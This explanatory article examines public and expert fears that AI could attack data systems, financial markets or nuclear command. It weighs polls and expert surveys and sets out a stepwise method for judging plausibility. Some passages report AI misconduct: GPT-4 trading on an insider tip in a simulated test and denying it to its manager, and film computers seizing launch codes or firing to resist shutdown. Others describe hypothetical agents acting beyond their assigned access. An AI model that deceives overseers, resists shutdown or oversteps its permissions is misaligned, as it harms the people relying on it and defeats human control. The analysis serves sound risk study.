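# Public fears of AI attacks on financial markets, data systems and nuclear command, and how plausible they are

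## The feared scenarios and the systems they involve

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that does work that used to need a human mind, such as recognising images, writing text and computer code, or planning a series of steps. Since at least the 1980s, people have feared that AI could cause a sudden disaster, and they tend to describe the same few scenarios: computer networks fail, or the records of banks, hospitals and governments vanish; share prices collapse in minutes and bring down the financial system; nuclear missiles launch. Engineered diseases come up just as often, but they depend on laboratories, whereas networks, markets and missile forces already run on computer systems that few outsiders have seen at work.

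### Where the scenarios come from

Two American films supplied much of the imagery. In *WarGames* (1983), Air Force officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill, so engineers hand control of the missiles to WOPR, a supercomputer that constantly runs war simulations. A teenage hacker looking for computer games dials into it and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR cannot tell a simulation from the real thing. It fills the screens at NORAD, the air defence headquarters, with false Soviet bombers and missiles, and the officers prepare to retaliate. After they learn that the attack is false, WOPR starts working out the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet comes to see all humans as a threat and deliberately starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. In the 1991 sequel, its operators try to switch it off, and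 it fires at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). A few days later, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at a meeting whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. The reply came a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." The Defense Department overhauled its computer security, and Congress, whose members had watched clips of the film at hearings, passed an anti-hacking law. Reagan also issued a directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems, which Physics Today dated to 17 September 1984, about fifteen months after the film's premiere, so other reasons may also have played a part. Reagan's question and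 the policy that followed were about hackers like the boy in the film, not the computer that tried to launch the missiles.

Specialists still mention both films. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, brought them up when the host asked for the history of the debate. He also mentioned a real system, the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was designed to allow retaliation even after an attack had killed the leadership.

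The present wave of concern owes more to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement ranks AI with nuclear war as a danger of similar weight, but it does not claim that AI would cause a nuclear war or describe how AI could cause extinction.

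Campaign groups have published lists of feared scenarios. Eisenpress (2024) wrote *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The list covers cyberattacks, AI in nuclear command and the "flash crash" of 2010, a plunge in American share prices that Eisenpress blamed on trading algorithms too fast for people to oversee. A longer overview on the Center for AI Safety's website includes attacks on power grids, automated military retaliation and "flash wars", in which automated systems on two sides would escalate a conflict the way trading programs drove down prices in 2010.

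The evidence behind such lists is uneven, and Eisenpress cautioned that his examples were not necessarily the most likely risks. For cyberattacks, he cited the US State Department, which said in October 2023 that it had seen North Korean and other state and criminal actors try to use AI models to write malicious software faster. He also cited $6.9 billion in cybercrime losses in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His market example was a real event, but it involved trading programs much older than today's AI models. For nuclear command, he cited an eight-minute fictional video that the institute had made itself.

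### Four causes under one headline

Popular accounts usually sort the danger by who is in control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn a very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of one. This leaves out disasters that no person or AI intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, uses categories that can include them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider harms to society from the spread of AI. Malfunctions include both a program that misreads a radar image and one that starts doing something its owners had forbidden, and a defence against one of these may be useless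 against the other.

AI-related harm involving networks, markets and nuclear forces can have four distinct causes. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. An unauthorised action is one that an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) takes without permission from its developers or users. An accident is a failure in which the system stops or gives a wrong output. Overreliance occurs when people rely on an AI system for more than it can do and make bad decisions as a result.

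The headline "AI starts nuclear war" could describe misuse, such as a hostile group using an AI model to break into a warning network and plant false signs of a missile attack. The AI would have done just what its users wanted. The headline could equally describe an AI agent that a defence ministry had set to test the security of its own networks, and that went beyond the machines it was assigned and interfered with a live one without permission.

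In another version, image-recognition software at an early-warning centre, where satellites, radars and analysts watch for missiles, mistakes a harmless flash for the exhaust of a rising rocket. The software makes this error without breaking any rule or pursuing an aim of its own. In the last version, the software works as its makers intended. A president has a few minutes to decide, and aides bring a program's estimate that an attack is "probably" under way. The radars have found nothing so far, but the president gives the order anyway, mistaking the estimate for knowledge.

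The remedies for these cases have little in common, even though a newspaper could give each the same four-word headline. Better protection against intruders would help in the first case but would do nothing about the flash. A second, independent sensor might expose the flash but would not restrain an agent with access to the wrong network. No engineering fix by itself would have helped the president, who needed more time or more doubt.

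Any real event would probably have more than one of these causes. An accident in a warning system, for example, usually does harm only if someone also shows bad judgement by believing the false alarm. The film *WarGames* includes three of the four causes: the computer treats a simulation as real, the officers trust their screens, and the computer then tries to obtain the launch codes without authorization. Misuse is absent, because the boy who starts the simulation only wants to play a game.

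Finding out which cause was at work can also take an investigation. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's poor vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

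Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued from cases like this one that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, and on the one person or machine that took it, when the danger may have built up over a long time through competition and incentives. They called this third kind of risk structural, and their main example was nuclear. Deterrence depends on each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI made it much easier to analyze sensor data and so to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared for its forces might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it didn't want war. This could happen without anyone misusing AI, any AI system failing, or AI playing any part in the decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)*, by Dan Hendrycks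 and colleagues, has a similar scheme, with intentional, accidental, structural and "internal" causes, the last meaning an AI system that pursues undesirable aims of its own. Structural pressure can contribute to any of the four causes, since a government or a bank in a hurry is more likely to install software it has not tested and to trust it too soon.

### Agents, data systems, markets and nuclear command

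An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. By itself, a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and give it a goal. The model writes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next step, until the task is done. Agents are attractive because they need little human direction. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Published*, a notice from the German AI research centre DFKI, experts point out that people therefore have less control over what an agent does, so an unreliable model can do more damage.

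OpenAI's GPT-4 was involved in two early cases, one of misuse by a developer and one in which the model did what it had been told not to do. The Center for AI Safety recounts that a month after GPT-4's launch in 2023, a developer used it to run "ChaosGPT", an agent told to destroy humanity. The agent followed its instructions by collecting research on nuclear weapons, trying to enlist other AIs and writing some tweets, but it had no means of doing more. Eisenpress describes an experiment in which researchers set GPT-4 up as a stock trader in a simulated market, gave it an insider tip and warned it that trading on the tip would be illegal. GPT-4 left the tip alone at first, but traded on it as the pressure to make a profit grew, then denied this to its simulated manager. The researchers had supplied both the tip and the pressure.

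A data system is a set of computers, storage, software and network links that keeps records and lets people and programs read or change them. Banks use data systems for account ledgers, and hospitals use them for patient files. "Taking down" such a system can mean making its records unreachable for hours or days, which everybody notices at once. It can also mean erasing the records, which is worse, especially if the owner has no recent copy out of the attacker's reach. Altering them may be the worst, because people may not notice for weeks, and by then the copies contain the same errors. Some data systems also control machinery. Power grid operators use them to read meters and to open and close switches, so an attack on these systems can cause a blackout.

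Financial markets need several such systems to work together. A share trade begins on an exchange, which matches an order to buy with an order to sell and so sets the price. A clearing house then becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. It works out what each firm owes once its trades have offset one another, and holds collateral in case a firm cannot pay. The shares and the money then change hands, for most American shares on the next business day. The money travels through payment systems, which move balances between banks, often across accounts that the banks hold at a central bank. Wages and rents also depend on payment systems.

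A burst of bad trading can make a share price crash in minutes while clearing and payments continue as usual, and the people who sold at the bottom bear the loss. A failure in clearing or payments could do harm even when prices are steady. Firms would not know whether they were going to receive the money owed to them, and some would hold back their own payments until they knew. Regulators use the term "systemic risk" for the danger that one failure will lead to others in this way until the financial system stops working.

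Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn a country of an attack and let its leaders order and control the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department, all in support of the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. The service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that these systems have to work at all times, including during and after an attack on the country.

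That requirement follows from deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American land-based missiles, submarines and bombers can strike under any circumstances. These forces can deter an attack only if orders can reach them.

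"AI in nuclear command" can mean anything from software that sorts satellite images to a machine that gives the order to fire. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms policy towards Russia, complained that people misstate the issue as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and detection, but wants the president to keep the decision to use the weapons. Outsiders can't easily establish how far the nuclear powers have already gone. In the same discussion, Vaddi said that how each country is bringing AI into its armed forces is a well-kept secret.

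## What the public and specialists say they fear

American polling firms have asked the public about AI disasters since at least 2023. People's answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded and which answers they can choose from.

### What Americans have told pollsters

In *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the polling firm Verasight reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about "Cyberattacks with AI". This was one item on a list under the question "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" Verasight surveyed 1,509 American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points.

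Verasight's 85% combines the 31.8% of people who were extremely concerned, the 26.2% who were very concerned and the 27.2% who were somewhat concerned. Another 6.2% said they were unfamiliar with the topic, and 8.6% chose "not at all concerned". The survey offered no option between "somewhat" and "not at all", so many people with a faint worry probably chose "somewhat". Counting only those who were extremely or very concerned gives 58%, which is still a majority.

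In a poll for Reuters that same month, Ipsos did offer "not very concerned" as an answer, and between 14% and 26% of people chose it, depending on the item. From 13 to 18 August, Ipsos (2025) asked 4,446 adults how concerned they were about four things "when it comes to Artificial intelligence", with a margin of error of 1.5 points. It found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about "AI being used to cause political chaos by our rivals", 71% about permanent job losses, 66% about people replacing their relationships with AI companions, and 61% about the electricity that AI needs. Ipsos' press release, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), included the figure for jobs but not the higher one for rivals.

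Ipsos did not ask whether AI might attack computer networks, crash markets or launch nuclear weapons. The closest items in its survey were two general statements. Two-thirds (67%) agreed that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately be unable to control. On the second statement, 58% agreed that AI's "uncontrollable effects" could be so harmful that they may put the future of humankind at risk, while 20% disagreed and 20% didn't know. The second statement is a weak claim because it is hedged with both "could" and "may", and its wording presupposes that the effects are uncontrollable.

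Two polls six months apart seem to show a big change in opinion on military uses of AI. In August 2025, 48% of Ipsos respondents agreed that the government should not use AI to determine the target of a military strike, while 24% disagreed and 26% didn't know. In February 2026, 79% of Americans said that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The later figure is from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a memo on a poll that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, commissioned from Morning Consult. Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults online on 25 February, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits an AI company may set on military use of its products.

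The wording is a better explanation for the difference than the dispute is. Someone who is content for software to pick out a target but wants an officer to approve the strike would have disagreed with the Ipsos statement and agreed with Morning Consult's. The dispute probably explains little, since 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it.

"Any use of lethal force" would include nuclear weapons, but the memo does not mention them, and respondents may well have been thinking of drones. Morning Consult also asked about six specific worries. Misinformation came highest, with 56% "very concerned". Majorities were also "very concerned" about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement (54%), AI errors in high-stakes military situations with nobody to intervene (54%) and other nations using military AI against the United States (53%). All six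 results were within three points of each other, too close to rank the worries clearly. In the same poll, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop AI-controlled weapons, if only to understand them and defend against them, but only 21% wanted to deploy them.

Misinformation also ranked first in a smaller study with a longer list. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 common AI worries from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored clearly higher than nearly everything else. Job losses, concentration of power and "slaughterbots" (weapons that find and kill people without human oversight) came next, but their scores were too close together for the order to mean much. The average rating was above "somewhat concerned"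 for every worry except the suffering of AI systems.

Some of the descriptions were vivid, such as one about criminals who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent. Reading 16 descriptions in a row could well make people more worried than they usually are. Before participants read any of them, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% about its effects on their own lives.

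### How the question changes the answer

Many Americans fear financial collapse, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes even when AI isn't mentioned. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) ranks dozens of fears by the share of Americans who said they were afraid or very afraid. Economic or financial collapse came third at 58.2%, and cyber-terrorism fourth at 55.9%. Russia using nuclear weapons scored 53.7%, and a collapse of the electrical grid 47.1%. The only item about AI, that it would replace people at work, scored 49.2%. "Technology that I don't understand" scored 25.9%.

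This makes it hard to know what people mean when they say they fear "cyberattacks with AI". Verasight found that 58% were extremely or very concerned, close to the 55.9% in Chapman's survey who were afraid of cyber-terrorism in general. The two surveys used different samples and scales, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the words "with AI" added little to an existing fear. A pollster could test this by mentioning AI to only a random half of a sample. It is also hard to separate fear of AI attacks on markets from general economic worry. In the August 2025 Ipsos poll, 58% were concerned about the stock market and 73% about a recession, in questions unrelated to AI.

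The polls from 2023 are too old to show how worried people are now, but they are the best evidence on how questions affect answers. In April of that year, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Just before that question, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more pessimistic. It then polled 1,000 citizens, this time asking about human extinction in general first, letting people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listing AI alongside eight other possible causes. The results were almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

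AI, at 46%, came only fifth on the longer list. Two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war, while a pandemic and climate change each worried just over half. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so "somewhat concerned" can't be a very demanding standard. Only 43% were concerned about extinction from any cause, a lower share than for AI alone. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific story likelier than the general case that contains it.

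Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in the same month and asked them to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. AI came last of the five causes named, behind asteroids. Nearly half of Americans could still be concerned that AI would end humanity, because someone who thinks AI is almost as dangerous as nuclear war would choose nuclear war in this poll. The 4% therefore understates the worry, while counting everyone who is "at least somewhat concerned" overstates it.

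Rethink Priorities also pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous. People may mean that the event is probable, that it would be terrible or that they often worry about it. When it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% said little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. The time frame also made a difference. When YouGov asked without specifying one, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities specified one, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

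AI and nuclear weapons are separate items in the Rethink Priorities and YouGov polls and on Chapman's list. None of the three has an item for a nuclear war started by AI. Someone who feared such a war would have had to choose between AI and nuclear weapons in the Rethink Priorities poll. In YouGov's, that person could have expressed concern about both, but the results would not show that the two concerns were connected.

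The way a poll describes AI may affect the answers. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, but Rethink Priorities also offered a wider choice of answers, so we can't be sure which difference was responsible. Wording sometimes has little effect. YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development: one with no arguments, one that cited worried technology leaders, and one that also cited their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively.

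Opinion has since become more negative. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI was doing more harm than good in their daily lives. But the main fear it reported was job losses, which seven in ten expected AI to cause.

### Vivid dangers and doomsday headlines

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people don't fear dangers in proportion to the deaths they cause. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, and films and news reports can supply those examples. When Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards, they found that people most feared those they could not control, had not chosen and did not understand, especially if many people might die at once. Nuclear power fitted this description and frightened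 people far more than cars did, although cars kill many more people. An AI taking over a missile force also fits the description very closely.

Talking about AI as if it were a person may make the danger seem even more vivid. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that this habit makes imagined agents and minds easy to picture, but says nobody has yet established how much of the fear it causes.

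People don't always worry day to day about the dangers that frighten them when a pollster brings them up. In the Rethink Priorities data, everyday worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting it to cause extinction. One possible reason, according to Rethink Priorities, is that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. Another is that people may think about job loss more because they feel they could do something about it.

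Campaigners' warnings of extinction have also failed to mobilise the public for long, argued Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people. They attributed this to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and the lack of any link to their own lives. They argued that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more readily. A bank card that stops working or a city without power may have more in common with these everyday harms than with extinction, since most people have experienced both, at least on a small scale.

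Critics of doomsday talk say it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

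The experiments are large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it hard to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They are good evidence that a person can worry about present and long-term risks at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, because regulators have fixed budgets and parliaments have limited time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question. The experiments also affect how polls should be read. If a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe, a poll taken in a week of alarming AI news may partly reflect that coverage.

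### The experts' one-in-five estimate

The most detailed attempt to get numbers from specialists is a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The core team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland.

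The study divided AI risks into 24 types. For each type they knew about, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective measures against the risk. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts gave to the catastrophic level.

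For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21.0% if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). Only "dangerous capabilities" scored higher, at 21.5%. With the practical measures, the average for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. When every expert could name three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, although only 26.8% of the experts picked it.

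The one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years covers much more than mass death. Harm counted as catastrophic in the study if it met any one of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things that are hard to count, such as democracy or privacy.

The experts were estimating the probability of at least one of three outcomes, which were more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or less tangible harm on a civilisation scale. That probability can't be lower than the probability of more than a million deaths, but it can be much higher. An expert who saw a 1% chance of deaths on that scale and a separate 20% chance of losses above $100 billion would have answered 21%. So would an expert who thought mass death was the only real danger and gave it a 21% chance. The published average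 doesn't show which of these outcomes the experts had in mind.

It is easier to imagine an AI-assisted cyberattack reaching the financial threshold than the other one. Malicious software that shut down factories, ports and payment systems in many countries for weeks might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after trials because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledged that the harms at each threshold may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

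The category is also broad, covering malicious computer code, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts gave one estimate for all of these together, so it doesn't provide a separate probability for an AI-assisted nuclear attack or a crippling cyberattack. The category covers only misuse, in which a person uses AI as a tool or weapon, so it would exclude a warning program that mistook a flash for a missile. Leaders who trusted such a program too much would come closer to a risk that the study calls "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth of the 24 risks in severity.

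News stories can easily blur these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The article gave the full definition, including the $100 billion figure, a few paragraphs later, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have misunderstood the finding. Axios also connected the study to an OpenAI model's recent breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, but the experts had given their last answers in November 2025, before the breach.

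### How far such estimates can be trusted

The 272 experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. The researchers recruited them through their own database, participants' recommendations, professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey, about one in five. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated may have been less willing to take part in a three-round survey about 24 of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk, so many of them work on AI risk for a living. They also rated only the risks in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues suspected that they might be particularly worried about those. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Four-fifths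 of the group came from Europe or North America.

Specialists in a subject are also not necessarily good at forecasting it. Saeri and colleagues cited research that found specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as around 800 million deaths. The gap between their estimates and the specialists' must therefore come partly from the definition and partly from the people, and there is no way to tell how much each contributes. Saeri and colleagues considered their own figures broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but an order of magnitude below 21% is about 2%.

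An average can also hide disagreement. If seven experts out of ten assign 5 points to catastrophe and the other three assign 58, the average is about 21, which is far from what any of them believes. Saeri and colleagues reported that their experts disagreed most about these worst outcomes, and that the method revealed the disagreements but did not resolve them. They described the results as a summary of what experts believe and warned against reading them as measured frequencies.

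The study is more useful for comparisons, though even these are rough. The confidence intervals for the five most severe risks overlap, so weapons and cyberattacks may not be worse than, say, the concentration of power. The fall from 21% to 12% suggests that the experts think ordinary precautions would help a good deal, but the researchers described these precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The experts agreed more firmly about which sectors are most vulnerable, choosing information, finance and national security for most of the risks. One expert's reason was that AI in these fields is deeply embedded in critical decisions and failures have immediate, large-scale consequences.

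### What national security practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who have worked in defence and intelligence, conducted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They responded between late April and mid-July 2026, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. A majority saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate in continuing to pursue global AI leadership, according to IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

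That sentence describes how much risk the respondents would accept to keep ahead in AI, but doesn't estimate how large the risk is. Two people could agree that the limit had been reached even if one put the danger at 1% and the other at 30%. The phrase "at or above" also combines those who think the risk has passed what they would accept with those who think it is just within that limit, and someone in the second group could favour carrying on. It is also unclear from the word "catastrophe" whether respondents were thinking of a bank, a virus or a missile.

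The Institute for Security and Technology's page for its report *AI and the Future of National Security* lists the integration of AI into nuclear systems among respondents' urgent concerns, along with catastrophic risks in general and a lack of policy to deal with them. This concern is closer to the nuclear scenario than anything in the public polls, but it differs from the fear of an AI seizing the missiles, because governments would choose to integrate AI into nuclear systems.

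In IST's newsletter, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* presented the survey as the views of what Mauro called "the people who will actually make the calls". However, the press release describes a group that ranged from former under secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals, and most people like these no longer make such decisions. They do have experience that few AI researchers can match, but the group is small. Even if IST had drawn the 111 people at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

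The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind Eisenpress's list of catastrophic scenarios, also supported the survey. That is a reason to look closely at how the questions were asked, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. The survey is also not entirely independent of the Delphi study, because Tkeshelashvili co-authored both.

Some of the practitioners' concerns were mainly about government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI-driven threats, and worried that the US government depends so heavily on the AI industry for expertise that the industry could end up steering its own regulators. They also thought the government has no way to verify what the leading AI companies claim about their models.

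## How to test whether a scenario is plausible

A scenario can be possible but not plausible, or plausible but not probable. An event is possible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. Every bank computer in a country could break down on the same afternoon by coincidence, but that would take thousands of unrelated faults. A scenario is plausible if it could come about in a way that fits what we know about the systems and actors involved. If all the banks used software from one supplier, a faulty update could stop their computers together, so the scenario would be plausible. It still might not be probable, which in everyday speech means more likely than not. The chance of a plausible event may be one in three or one in a million.

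Scenario planners write contrasting accounts of the future so that a company or government can prepare for several of them. They have long disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to these scenarios. The oil company Shell avoided using probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning them requires a complete list of outcomes, which planners can't make because there may be outcomes nobody has imagined. Other planners do assign probabilities, and *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues that the two approaches should no longer be treated as mutually exclusive.

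Many people may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". In an experiment by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, participants estimated extreme outcomes for either new waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom or the country's housing market. One group had to give extreme but still "probable" values, and another had to give extreme but still "plausible" ones. The two groups' answers were not significantly different. A third group, which had to give "surprising" values, chose more extreme ones.

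According to Derbyshire and colleagues, this is probably because people judge both plausibility and probability by comparing a scenario with what has already happened. As a result, people may mistake experts' view that an AI-caused blackout is plausible for a forecast, or dismiss a danger as implausible only because it is new. In 1981, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed that assessments include a category called "other", for scenarios nobody has thought of yet. Including it is a useful reminder that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

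### Six questions about a scenario

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to erase a large bank's account records, and payments stop across the country. To judge whether this is plausible, we can ask whether there is a complete causal path to that outcome, whether the actor has the capability and can reach the target, what would make it act, what could interrupt the attack, and whether anything similar has happened, and at what scale.

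Short versions of a scenario usually leave out the steps between the first event and the last. Between "AI hacks bank" and "economy collapses", the agent must get into the bank's network, find the ledgers, obtain permission to change them and destroy the copies. The bank must then fail to rebuild its records in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on possible routes from AI to human extinction, argues that each step in a scenario needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI agent can break into a network supports only one step of the bank scenario.

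Capability means being able to carry out each step under real conditions. Breaking into a practice network is weaker evidence of capability than breaking into a working bank, where staff are watching and a mistake may set off an alarm. What the AI adds also matters. If the same criminals could have carried out the attack without it, the AI may only let them work faster or attack more banks, though that could still be important.

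Even a very capable agent needs a way to reach its target. ChaosGPT was told to destroy humanity but had no access to anything that could kill people. In the bank scenario, an agent can't erase a disconnected tape in a vault. But an agent doesn't need to break in if the owners give it access, for example if the bank has given a maintenance agent broad permissions over its ledgers.

Attackers also need a reason to act. An extortion gang would normally rather lock records and sell back the key than erase them, since it can't ransom records that no longer exist. A hostile government might prefer to destroy them but fear retaliation. An AI agent could do harm without hostility, since Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may choose harmful actions because they help it complete its task. For example, an agent told to free up storage might delete ledgers it had classed as duplicates. If the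 scenario is an accident, it should explain what would trigger it.

A complete scenario also has to explain why each barrier fails, and whether people notice the problem in time to use it. Software might flag the unusual deletions, the bank might require a person to approve them, or engineers might disconnect the network. Frightening stories often leave out the people who could intervene, while reassuring ones often assume that someone is always on duty.

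Past events can show that some steps in a scenario are realistic, but they need to match its scale. One bank going offline for a day doesn't establish that a whole country could lose its payment system for a month. Larger failures can also work differently from small ones. Other banks can lend money to one that is in trouble, but they may be unable to if they are all in trouble together. The absence of a precedent is good evidence against a scenario when the same conditions have existed for a long time, but much weaker evidence when the technology is a few years old.

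### Multiplying the steps

If we could estimate the chance of each step, we could calculate the chance of the whole chain. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The criminals obtain a capable agent | 0.8 | 80% |
| The agent breaks into the bank's network | 0.5 | 40% |
| It gains permission to change the ledgers | 0.3 | 12% |
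| It erases the copies too | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| The bank can't rebuild its records before payments stop nationwide | 0.5 | 1.2% |

No single step looks very unlikely, and the first is close to certain, yet the whole chain succeeds only 1.2% of the time. Each number in the middle column is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds if all the previous steps have. Very few bank attackers could erase the bank's backups, but one who already controls the ledgers has a much better chance. Using the figure for attackers in general would make the result too low.

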